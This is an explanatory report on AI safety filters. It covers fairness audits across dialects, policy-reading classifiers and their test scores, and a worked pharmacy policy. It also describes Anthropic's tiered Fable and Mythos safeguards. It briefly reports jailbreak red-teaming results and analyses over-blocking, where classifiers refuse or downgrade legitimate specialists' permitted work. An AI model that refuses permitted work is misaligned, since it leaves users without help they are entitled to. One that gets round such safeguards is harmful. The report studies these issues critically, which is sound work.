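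Subasi and Chudziak found no significant gap between language groups at the final decision. The system wrongly flagged 9.9% of harmless Vietnamese clips, 8.7% of harmless English clips and 16.7% (2 of 12) of harmless clips in an unidentified language. They estimate that their test had about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. With only 12 clips in the unidentified group, its false positive rate would have to reach 45% to 50% before the test became reliable. The lack of a significant gap therefore can't show that the decisions are fair.

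It is also unclear whether the lost text matters. Removing either the speech or the on-screen text changed the error rates by no more than about two points, which suggests that the system relies mainly on the video. The most direct test would be to retrain the system with a higher limit, which Subasi and Chudziak did not do. Still, examining the input revealed a specific flaw that an engineer could try to fix, while the 12 clips at the end could not settle the question.

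### What a deployer should measure

A single accuracy figure can hide a doubling in wrongful blocks. In the dialect audit, NSFW-T's accuracy works out to 78.3% in standard English and 77.5% in African American English, but its false positive rate was twice as high in African American English. Accuracy barely changed because the filter also caught more harmful prompts in that dialect, which doesn't help users whose harmless requests are flagged.

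A deployer should measure the false positive rate and the true positive rate separately for each group, at the threshold it uses in practice. Demographic parity is a useful first check when nobody has labelled the messages, but the deployer should label a sample if it finds a gap and keep investigating even if it doesn't. If a service runs several filters, the deployer should also test the whole sequence, because gaps can add up.

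Paired prompts are the best starting point. A bank could take its customers' common questions and ask speakers of each relevant dialect to rewrite them. The useful pairs are those where the filter blocks one version and allows the other. Suppose that among 2,400 pairs of harmless questions, the filter blocks only the dialect version 60 times and only the standard version 20 times. If dialect made no difference, those 80 pairs should split about evenly, and a 60 to 20 split would almost never happen by chance.

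The bank also needs a sample of real messages, since rewritten questions may not include everything customers write. The groups in this sample have to be much larger. If the false positive rate is 4% in one group and 2% in another, the bank would need about 1,140 harmless messages from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it can't collect that many, it should report the uncertainty instead of concluding that there is no gap.

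Sending doubtful cases to human reviewers won't necessarily help the groups with the most errors. When Surana set aside the 30% of comments the ordinary filter was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But comments mentioning white people still had an error rate 11.4 percentage points higher than comments mentioning no group, because the filter was confident in many of its mistakes. Reviewers should also see some of the messages the filter blocked with high confidence.

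The bank will have to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes the filter. In October 2025, OpenAI shut down the model that Achara and Chhabra audited, according to the company's *Deprecations*. Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. A customer that has kept its own labelled prompts can run them through each possible replacement before switching.

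## Filters that read a written policy

Most of the filters described so far use their supplier's definition of harm. A customer can adjust the threshold or switch suppliers, but a pharmacy and a games forum that use the same filter get the same definition. Newer filters take the customer's own rules as text along with each message, so the staff who write a company's ethics policy can change what the filter blocks by editing a document. Tests suggest that these filters handle short, separate rules fairly well but do badly with long policies that have many exceptions.

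### From Llama Guard to gpt-oss-safeguard

Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a language model trained to classify prompts and answers. In *AI Ethics by Design*, Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu (2024) list its original categories, none of which covers bad medical advice: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Customers could put their own categories in the prompt, but Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, point out that the list had to be short, which left little room for detailed rules.

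A conventional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled using the policy. It never receives the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. If a pharmacy decides to let its chatbot repeat the doses printed on a medicine's leaflet, somebody has to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that judges text against a written policy. The developer puts the policy in the system message and the text in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies, which can be a single 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a fuller record with a short rationale. The developer's own software then blocks the text, sends it to a person or does nothing.

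### Accuracy with short and long policies

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares both models with Safety Reasoner, the internal OpenAI tool they are based on, and with general models. In the first test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its verdict was right under every policy.

| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
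|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the base model | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% counts only cases where the filter judged every policy correctly, so its accuracy on a single policy could be much higher. A filter that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single one. The tests also used OpenAI's own policies or prompts adapted from them, so they don't measure how well the model follows rules written by a pharmacist.

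Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *SafePyramid*. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations on subjects including privacy, fraud and specialised advice, and paired each conversation with three policies. The easiest policy had about 16 separate rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest expressed a similar structure in invented terms, so a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety. The table shows how often each model named exactly the rules a conversation broke.

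| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

When the policy contained exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never found the exact set of broken rules. Its success rate rose to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant clauses. The model could apply most of the rules but couldn't work out how they combined. A deployer can copy this method, but must decide in advance which exceptions belong with which rule and run many checks on each message.

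Exact matching is a harsh test because each conversation broke five to seven rules on average. A pharmacy that blocks an answer for any violation needs to find only one. But if an answer has only one violation, an incorrectly applied exception can let it through. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its wording, even though other details ruled it out.

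A custom policy can work better than a fixed one. *SafePro* (2026), a test of AI agents doing professional work, compared gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, using a policy written for the test, with Qwen3Guard, which has built-in definitions. It reports that gpt-oss-safeguard did much better, though general models prompted to act as judges were more accurate still.

### Cost, delay and faster successors

Written reasoning is slow because the model produces it one token at a time. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) puts the delay for generative filters at seconds per check, while the small trained classifier in Red Hat's test had a median delay of 45 milliseconds. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. It also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands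 of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI addresses this by running a small classifier first and sending only the relevant messages to the reasoning model. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and the classifier passes on 500. At two seconds each, the reasoning model needs about 17 minutes of processing instead of five and a half hours. But if the classifier passes on 95% of the bad answers and the reasoning model catches 90% of those, the pair catches only 85.5%. The classifier also reduces the benefit of having rules that anyone can edit. If the pharmacy adds herbal remedies to its policy and the classifier doesn't recognise them as medical, the new rule will never be applied to them.

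Decision models, which spread quickly in 2026, avoid much of the delay. Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) describes them as language models tuned to choose among preset options and report a confidence level instead of writing text. In October 2026, the safety company Musubi and the non-profit ROOST introduced PolicyLM-1.7B, which takes a written policy and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of several categories, fast enough for live chat. The same month, Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced an open-weight rival that answers many policy questions in one pass.

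In November, Pitis and colleagues published a verifier that checks 1,000 written criteria against a long conversation in 1.81 seconds on one high-end chip. It processes the conversation once, then judges each criterion separately and returns yes, no or not applicable. Somebody must first break the policy into questions it can answer from the conversation alone, such as "Does the answer recommend a dose?" rather than "Does the answer comply with medicines law?"

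Speed alone is a poor reason to switch. DynaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version takes about 12 milliseconds per check, but the larger version did very badly in Zhang and colleagues' test. A model that returns only scores also gives reviewers no rationale.

### Turning "no unqualified medical advice" into a filter

Suppose the pharmacy wants to check its chatbot's answers against the principle "do not give unqualified medical advice". This is a good test case because the risk taxonomy from Singapore's GovTech includes medical advice, but LionGuard 2 does not cover it.

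The word "unqualified" in the principle is ambiguous. It may mean that the adviser has no medical qualification, in which case a chatbot must never give medical advice. It may also mean "without reservations", in which case a warning to consult a doctor would be enough. The first reading protects customers from a confident mistake, while the second helps people who can't easily see a doctor, though some of them will ignore the warning. The pharmacy has to decide which group to put first. Suppose it chooses the first reading and defines medical advice as telling a particular person what illness they have or what to do about a symptom or medicine.

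OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with instructions, definitions, allowed and forbidden content, and four to six short borderline examples. Writers should avoid words such as "usually" and say which rule takes priority when two conflict. The pharmacy's policy forbids diagnoses, doses that differ from the leaflet, and instructions to start, stop or combine prescription medicines. It allows general facts, the leaflet's text and directions to professional help. To write the borderline examples, the pharmacy must then decide cases that the definition left open.

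| The chatbot's answer | Label | The judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the leaflet's dose for a four-year-old | Allowed | Easy access to the dose matters more than the risk that a parent gave the wrong age |
| Says a rash "sounds like chickenpox, but ask a pharmacist" | Forbidden | Customers may remember the diagnosis and forget the caveat |
| Tells a parent whose child drank a bottle of paracetamol to get emergency help | Allowed | Delay is more dangerous than advice from a chatbot |
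| Says a cough can wait three weeks before seeing a doctor | Send to a pharmacist | The advice suits most people but could harm someone with a lung disease |

The policy needs an order of priority because the definition alone would forbid the emergency answer, which gives a particular person instructions about a medicine. The policy must state that directions to seek urgent care are always allowed.

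The pharmacy then builds a test set of 600 chatbot answers, none of them used as examples in the policy. Two pharmacists label each answer without seeing each other's labels. Suppose they disagree on 60, and 40 of those concern herbal remedies. The policy is evidently unclear about whether a herbal remedy is a medicine. The pharmacy can add a sentence to settle this, but that sentence will reflect a view about how cautious to be with products it also sells. For the other 20, it could take the stricter label or ask a third person. Dropping them would make the filter look more accurate than it is. Pharmacists may also be stricter than customers would want, so choosing who labels the answers involves a judgement about whose interests count. The set should include the languages and dialects that customers use, given the gaps that audits have found in other filters.

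The last step is the threshold. gpt-oss-safeguard returns a label, and if the policy asks for a confidence, the model writes a word such as "high". A decision model returns a score that the pharmacy can compare with a threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes another way to get a score, using the probability that the model assigns to "safe" or "unsafe" as the first token of its reply.

Suppose that 100 of the chatbot's 10,000 daily answers break the policy, and that the test set gives these error rates:

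| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Bad answers missed per day | Good answers blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 6% | 5 | 594 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 1% | 20 | 99 |

The lower threshold stops 15 more bad answers but blocks 495 more good ones, or 33 good answers for each bad one. It is worth choosing only if a missed bad answer does more than 33 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The harm from a wrongful block depends partly on what happens next. If a pharmacist replies within a minute, the block does little harm. If nobody is on duty at night, it may leave a parent without the dose given in the leaflet. The pharmacy could reasonably use different thresholds by day and by night.

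### Mozilla.ai's tests with asylum seekers' questions

Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested policy-reading filters on advice for refugees, where general definitions of harm are of little use. Advice to contact one's embassy is harmless for most people but could expose a political refugee to arrest. Earlier in the project, native speakers had scored chatbots' answers to refugees' questions in several languages. The team turned recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals and missing disclaimers, into written policies in English and Farsi. Red Hat and Microsoft leave it to their customers to turn assessment findings into filters.

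The team wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, translated them into Farsi, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small all 60. Three guardrails then judged the 180 answers, once with the policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi. FlowJudge scored compliance from 1 to 5, and Glider scored it from 0 to 4. AnyLLM used GPT-5-nano, a small general model, to return a pass or a fail. An author fluent in Farsi also scored the answers for comparison.

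FlowJudge was lenient, especially in Farsi. It gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of 4.65 under the English policy and 4.82 under the Farsi one, while the human score was 3.55. Glider was too strict. It gave GPT-4o's Farsi answers 1.30 and 1.43, while the human score on Glider's scale was 2.93.

An ideal filter would give an answer the same score whichever language the policy was in. Glider's score changed by at least two points in 78 of the 180 cases (43%), while FlowJudge's changed that much in only three. FlowJudge's consistency is weak evidence of quality, because a filter that gave every answer full marks would also be perfectly consistent. AnyLLM changed its verdict in about 15% of cases, averaged over three runs. It failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and three under the Farsi policy, while the human reviewer failed none.

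These figures come from one human scorer and few questions. Mozilla.ai ran Glider and FlowJudge only once under each policy, so some of Glider's changes may be random variation. The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's multilingual test of that model used general-knowledge questions, and the larger version at its highest reasoning setting scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. That test did not measure how well the model applies a policy in either language.

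The guardrails' explanations were sometimes false. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that didn't appear in it. FlowJudge marked down another answer for discouraging medical help, although the answer hadn't done so. The guardrails also confirmed legal deadlines and contact details that they had no means of checking.

Mozilla.ai therefore built a version that could search the web and took it to FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability, in Montreal in June 2026. Pakzad (2026) reports in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that 35 participants chose scenarios and policies and compared verdicts on the same answers with and without search. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time. With search, one answer scored higher after the guardrail confirmed its factual claims, and another fell from a pass to borderline after the guardrail found an error.

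The 90% probably understates what search can do. A guardrail using Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 4.1 tool calls per run on average, but one using GPT-5 Nano made only 0.2, so most of its runs "with search" involved no searching. Pakzad doesn't report how often the changed verdicts were correct, which a deployer would need to know before accepting the extra delay.

### Rules that conflict

Preamble, an American AI security company, proposed in 2024 that users without technical training should write their own ethical rules for AI. In the design by Šekrst and two colleagues, all affiliated with the company, a rule can be a fixed pattern such as a phone number, a sentence in plain language, or a trained classifier. Rules combine into policies, and an assistant has one set of policies for what users may ask and another for what it may answer. The user also chooses whether a violation leads to redaction,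 a warning or a block.

They argue that different people's values often clash, but that one user's rules rarely contradict each other in practice. The pharmacy's rules would soon contradict each other. A privacy rule might forbid the chatbot to ask about a customer's health, while a safety rule forbids it to repeat a child's dose without checking for other medicines. Both rules are sensible, but the chatbot can't follow both and still answer the parent.

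Šekrst and colleagues suggest several ways to handle conflicting rules. One is to represent each rule as a vector, a list of numbers, and take a weighted average when two rules partly conflict. They don't explain how to turn a rule into a vector, and an average is little help when the chatbot must either ask a question or not ask it. Their more practical suggestions are a fixed order of priority, rules that apply only in certain situations, and referral to a person. For example, the pharmacy could let the chatbot ask about other medicines only when a customer wants a dose. But this adds another exception to the policy, and gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions badly when it had to read the whole policy. Ordinary software could apply the exception more reliably, using the filter's separate verdicts on whether the customer asked for a dose and whether the chatbot asked about health.

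### Editing a rule safely

The best argument for policy-reading filters is that the person who understands a harm can change the rule without waiting for an engineer. For example, a pharmacist who learns that a medicine has been recalled could have a new rule running the same day. OpenAI says it often launches a model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use.

Because a written policy is easy to change, a careless edit can reach every customer within hours. OpenAI says in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. It published ready-written policies for gpt-oss-safeguard that developers can adapt. They cover six subjects, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, but not medical advice.

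A pharmacy can manage the risk much as programmers manage changes to code. It keeps every version of the policy, with the author and the reason for each change, and logs which version produced each verdict. Before a new version goes live, the pharmacy runs a regression test by judging the same 600 labelled answers again and comparing the results. If an edit corrects 14 old errors and introduces 11 new ones, accuracy rises by half a percentage point, but the pharmacist should still reject the edit if eight of the new errors concern doses for infants. The pharmacy can also run the old version twice. If ten verdicts differ between those two runs, some of the 25 changes are probably noise.

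The test has to cover the whole policy, because a new clause can affect verdicts under the old ones. OpenAI found small but meaningful losses of accuracy when it added more policies to the same prompt. Pitis and colleagues' verifier avoids this by judging each criterion without access to the others. An edit to one question can't change the verdict on another, so the pharmacy would need to retest only the edited question and any decision that depends on it.

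Regression tests are less useful for checking explanations, because a filter can reach the right verdict and give a false reason. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. A customer who appeals against a block could then get a fluent explanation based on a rule that played no part in the decision. If the policy requires the filter to quote the offending words, a simple program can catch some of these errors by checking that the words appear in the answer. This check would have exposed the names that Glider invented. To test whether the cited rule mattered, an engineer can delete it and run the filter again several times. If the verdict stays the same and no other rule covers the case, the pharmacy shouldn't give that explanation to the customer.

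## Claude Fable and Mythos: one model with two levels of access

A pharmacy can rewrite the policy for a filter it runs itself, but it can't edit the filters run by a model's developer. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has run unusually broad filters since June 2026. It releases its most capable model in two forms with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Claude Fable is available to anyone and has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other sensitive subjects. Claude Mythos is available only to users Anthropic has vetted and has some of those safeguards lifted.

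Access is split because the model's abilities are dual-use. An engineer fixing a software flaw and someone planning an attack may ask about the flaw in identical words. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and on 9 June it released Fable 5.

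Anthropic's system cards cover these misuse safeguards alongside bias, user wellbeing and child safety. But the June card's chapters on safeguards don't report whether the misuse classifiers stop legitimate users from some groups more often than those from others.

### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose a programmer at the pharmacy chain opens the Claude app and asks Fable 5 whether an outsider could exploit a flaw in the prescription system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two stages of cybersecurity checks. First, a probe screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity as it processes text. Anything suspicious then goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and its output and the probe's together determine whether the exchange is blocked.

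If the classifier blocks the programmer's question, the app sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and shows the programmer which model handled it. This fallback is usually more useful than a refusal and also limits what an attacker can gain. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the safeguards triggered so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

Fable handles flagged requests differently for companies that build their own products on it. The API blocks the request and returns a reason with a category, and no other model answers unless the developer has programmed a retry or opted in to automatic fallback. If the pharmacy's chatbot ran on Fable 5 and a parent's question about a toxic dose of paracetamol triggered the chemistry classifier, the parent might see only an error message. The pharmacy would need to set up a fallback and test it with the emergencies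 listed in its impact assessment.

At first, users weren't notified when one safeguard took effect. It was aimed at people using Fable to develop rival frontier models, for example by designing the infrastructure for training them. A repost by frb1, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, preserves the explanation from Anthropic's developer account. It says that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic reversed the decision within days and made these requests fall back visibly too. Visible fallback is fairer even if it catches more harmless requests, because users can't challenge an intervention they don't know about.

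### Changes up to version 5.2

Anthropic has since moved the boundary between allowed and blocked requests in both directions. At the end of June it added a cybersecurity classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also explained that it builds a "safety margin" into its classifiers, so that they block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

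Anthropic instead loosened its biology restrictions after launch. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed content from restricted content, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The change took several weeks, whereas a pharmacist could edit the policy-reading filters in a day.

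After the update, Fable could answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and help doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, which by then was the newer Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't publish the share of those requests that the old and new classifiers missed. Without those figures, readers can't tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

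Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for 5.1 reports fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also let all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic released the current version, 5.2, on 9 November, again in a public and a vetted form (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page, states that most Claude applications send requests flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5. Both models are older than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work. An older fallback model gives an attacker less help, but if Anthropic keeps the same fallback models while Fable improves, wrongly flagged users lose more with each new version.

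On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly across a broad mix of science. But a specialist who works only in a restricted field can't infer much from that average. For protein design, the product page lists a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2.

### What the launch figures measure

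People usually summarize how well the safeguards work with two figures from the June launch. The first is that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic based this on early data from before it tightened the cybersecurity classifier in June and loosened the biology classifier in August, so the current rate could be higher or lower. A session can also contain many requests, so a long working session with one flag counts the same as a single flagged question.

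The second figure is the more than 1,000 hours that outside testers spent without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most or all of the blocked tasks at once. Anthropic explains in the June card that it estimated this figure from a public competition, counting about 100,000 attempts as roughly 1,000 hours of effort, or 36 seconds each. The entrants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. A private competition on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. At 36 seconds each, that would be only 20 hours of work, though the private entrants may have spent longer per attempt.

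The 1,000 hours of testing are therefore decent evidence about this type of safeguard and weaker evidence about the specific safeguard Fable users have. Other tests add some support. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cybersecurity tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak by launch, and Anthropic doesn't claim its safeguards are unbreakable.

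### Why a low trigger rate can still burden legitimate users

Anthropic's launch post doesn't estimate how many sessions involve misuse, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Out of 100,000 sessions, 4% trigger a safeguard and 0.1% involve misuse. That makes 4,000 triggers and 100 cases of misuse. Even if the classifiers catch every case, the share of triggers that are correct is:

100 / 4,000 = 2.5%

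The other 3,900 triggers affect people who are doing nothing wrong. If the classifiers miss some of the misuse, the share of triggers that catch misuse is even lower. In one test of building software exploits, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), with nobody trying to evade them. But a better detection rate can't reduce the number of wrong triggers, because when misuse is rare, that number depends almost entirely on how often the classifiers flag harmless sessions.

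The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose that biologists and security staff account for 5,000 of the sessions, and that their work triggers the safeguards most of the time:

| Users (hypothetical) | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists and security staff | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| All users | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4% |

The overall rate is still 4%, but a specialist is about 57 times as likely as anyone else to be switched to a weaker model. An improvement like the August update would reduce the problem but not remove it. If biology caused 2,000 of the 4,000 fallbacks, cutting those by 85% would leave 300 biology fallbacks and 2,300 overall. At most 100 of the remaining 2,300 triggers, or 4.3%, could be correct.

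Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, so its false-positive rate excludes part of this burden. Virology is within that scope, so when a vaccine researcher's question falls back to Opus 5, the classifier has worked as intended. Anthropic could eliminate false positives and still block this researcher. A fairness assessment should therefore count all legitimate users who lose access, whether or not the classifier worked as intended.

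Anthropic says it blocks so widely because one misuse could be catastrophic and because intent is hard to judge in biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning a biological weapon could present the same steps as ordinary research.

In the hypothetical example, the classifiers interrupt 39 harmless sessions for each misuse they catch. That is easily worth it if the misuse is work on a weapon and the interrupted users just get a slightly worse answer. It is harder to justify for misuse that Opus would help with anyway, since the fallback then prevents very little. To judge the trade-off, outsiders would need to know what kinds of misuse the classifiers catch as well as how often they trigger.

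### What the system cards report on bias, wellbeing and child safety

Anthropic tested Fable 5 twice on most of these subjects, once through the API with no system prompt and once with the instructions it uses on its own site, claude.ai. The June results include:

| Test of Fable 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests handled safely | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Harmless but sensitive requests refused | 0.01% | 0.49% |
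| Child safety conversations handled appropriately | 88% | 96% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 58% | 96% |

The largest gap is in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 did worse than Mythos Preview, which scored 70%, though the margins of error are about 14 points. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards, more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, which they consider clinically contested advice. It was also more likely to give users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned, such as depression.

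Anthropic largely addressed these problems by rewriting the claude.ai system prompt, but that prompt doesn't protect customers of other companies. The pharmacy would have to write comparable instructions for its chatbot and test them in long conversations. Tests of single questions would look reassuring even without those instructions, because Fable 5 responded safely to 99.34% of single requests about self-harm with no system prompt.

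In child safety, Fable 5 handled every harmful request safely. Reviewers were less satisfied with answers to questions that might have a protective purpose. When asked for the warning signs of grooming, Mythos 5 added caveats but gave more specific detail than Mythos Preview had. In a few cases, the visible summary of the model's reasoning included sensitive content that the model withheld from its final answer. Anthropic advises developers to limit access to these summaries when users may include children.

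Anthropic tested for bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes that Red Hat also includes in its safety collection. Mythos 5 correctly answered 99.9% of the questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and 84.5% of those that give enough information to tell. Most of its mistakes were refusals to choose. It wrongly named the stereotyped person 51 times in nearly 30,000 cases, up from 17 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also compared answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political viewpoints. Fable 5 treated the two sides about as evenly as Opus 4.8, but it refused more often than other recent models, mostly when users asked for a one-sided essay or its own opinion.

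Anthropic didn't report a separate BBQ score for Fable because it considered the extra safeguards irrelevant to the benchmark's questions. That is reasonable, since a question about who struggled in a maths class shouldn't trigger a biology classifier. But it means the bias test covers the model without the classifiers, which are the main difference between the public version and the vetted one.

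The test of harmless but sensitive requests comes closest to connecting the two subjects. Anthropic ran it on Fable with the classifiers active, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but the card gives only one combined result, which could hide differences between languages. For example, if each language supplied an equal share of the prompts and every refusal on claude.ai were in Hindi, the overall rate of 0.49% would mean 3.4% in Hindi and zero in the rest. The test also measures refusals, so a harmless question that fell back to Opus and got an answer would presumably not count.

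The June card's chapters on cybersecurity and harmlessness give no classifier error rates by language, profession or region. The August biology update describes better service for healthcare professionals and continued blocking for research biologists, but gives no separate figures for the two groups. Anthropic could test for differences between languages without much difficulty by having native speakers write the same 1,000 harmless biology and security questions in each of the seven languages and publishing the fallback rate for each. Audits of other filters have used paired texts this way and found large gaps.

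The later results are another reason to report the two subjects together. In September, Anthropic found that version 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models did, while the cybersecurity classifiers produced fewer false positives. A customer who looked only at the misuse safeguards would have missed the decline in the model's responses.

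### Who gets Mythos and what a blocked researcher can do

Vetting lets Anthropic consider who is asking, which a classifier usually can't judge from a message. Anthropic began with the members of Project Glasswing and planned to add a small number of biology researchers. The exemptions match the user's field, so the planned biology access would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. By November, organisations could apply through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a similar programme for security work, with a model called GPT-6 Cyber.

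Some customers can benefit from Mythos without being vetted. Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for people to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. A bank can therefore use Mythos to find flaws in its own code without direct access to the model. This approach suits narrow, repeatable tasks better than open-ended research.

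A vaccine researcher whose questions keep falling back to the weaker model can use its answers, send feedback, or apply for verification. None of these options lets the researcher appeal a particular flag. Anthropic invites teams whose legitimate work is affected to apply, but its product page doesn't give detailed criteria, decision times, or options for rejected applicants. Applying is probably easier for someone at a large, well-known drug company with a compliance office than for an independent researcher or a student.

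Access can also depend on nationality. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to block foreign nationals anywhere from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos after government approval on 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. A researcher outside the United States could meet every scientific requirement and still lose access because of a decision unrelated to their work.

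Anthropic could reveal some of these problems by publishing acceptance rates by country and type of employer. If it approved 320 of 400 applicants from large institutions (80%) but 40 of 100 independent researchers (40%), for example, an outside reviewer would have reason to read a sample of rejected applications and check whether similar cases received the same decision. The gap alone wouldn't prove unfair treatment, because a larger share of the independent researchers might be unable to show a legitimate need.

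### What 30-day retention costs customers

With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that reaches it through other companies' platforms. Anthropic uses the data to monitor for new kinds of attack, including those spread over many requests, and to find and reduce false positives. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log all human access to it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

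For the pharmacy, this means a second copy of its customers' health questions on another company's systems. If its chatbot received 10,000 messages a day, Anthropic would hold 300,000 of them at any time. Even if one in a thousand involved misuse, 299,700 would be harmless. The pharmacy would have to cover this storage in its privacy assessment and tell its customers about it. A hospital or law firm whose contracts forbid outside storage might not be able to use Fable at all.

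Anthropic's promises limit what its own staff do with retained data, but a court or government agency may be able to demand that data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis for business customers, describes safety monitoring and potential government visibility as adjacent concepts.

Anthropic has since softened the rule. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported new privacy safeguards for business users alongside version 5.1. For version 5.2, Anthropic retains prompts and responses for 30 days by default, but it is developing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will store the prompts and responses on their own infrastructure, where automated monitoring will check them, so Anthropic won't need to keep a copy. Until the alternative is ready, eligible customers can use Fable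 5.2 with no retention.

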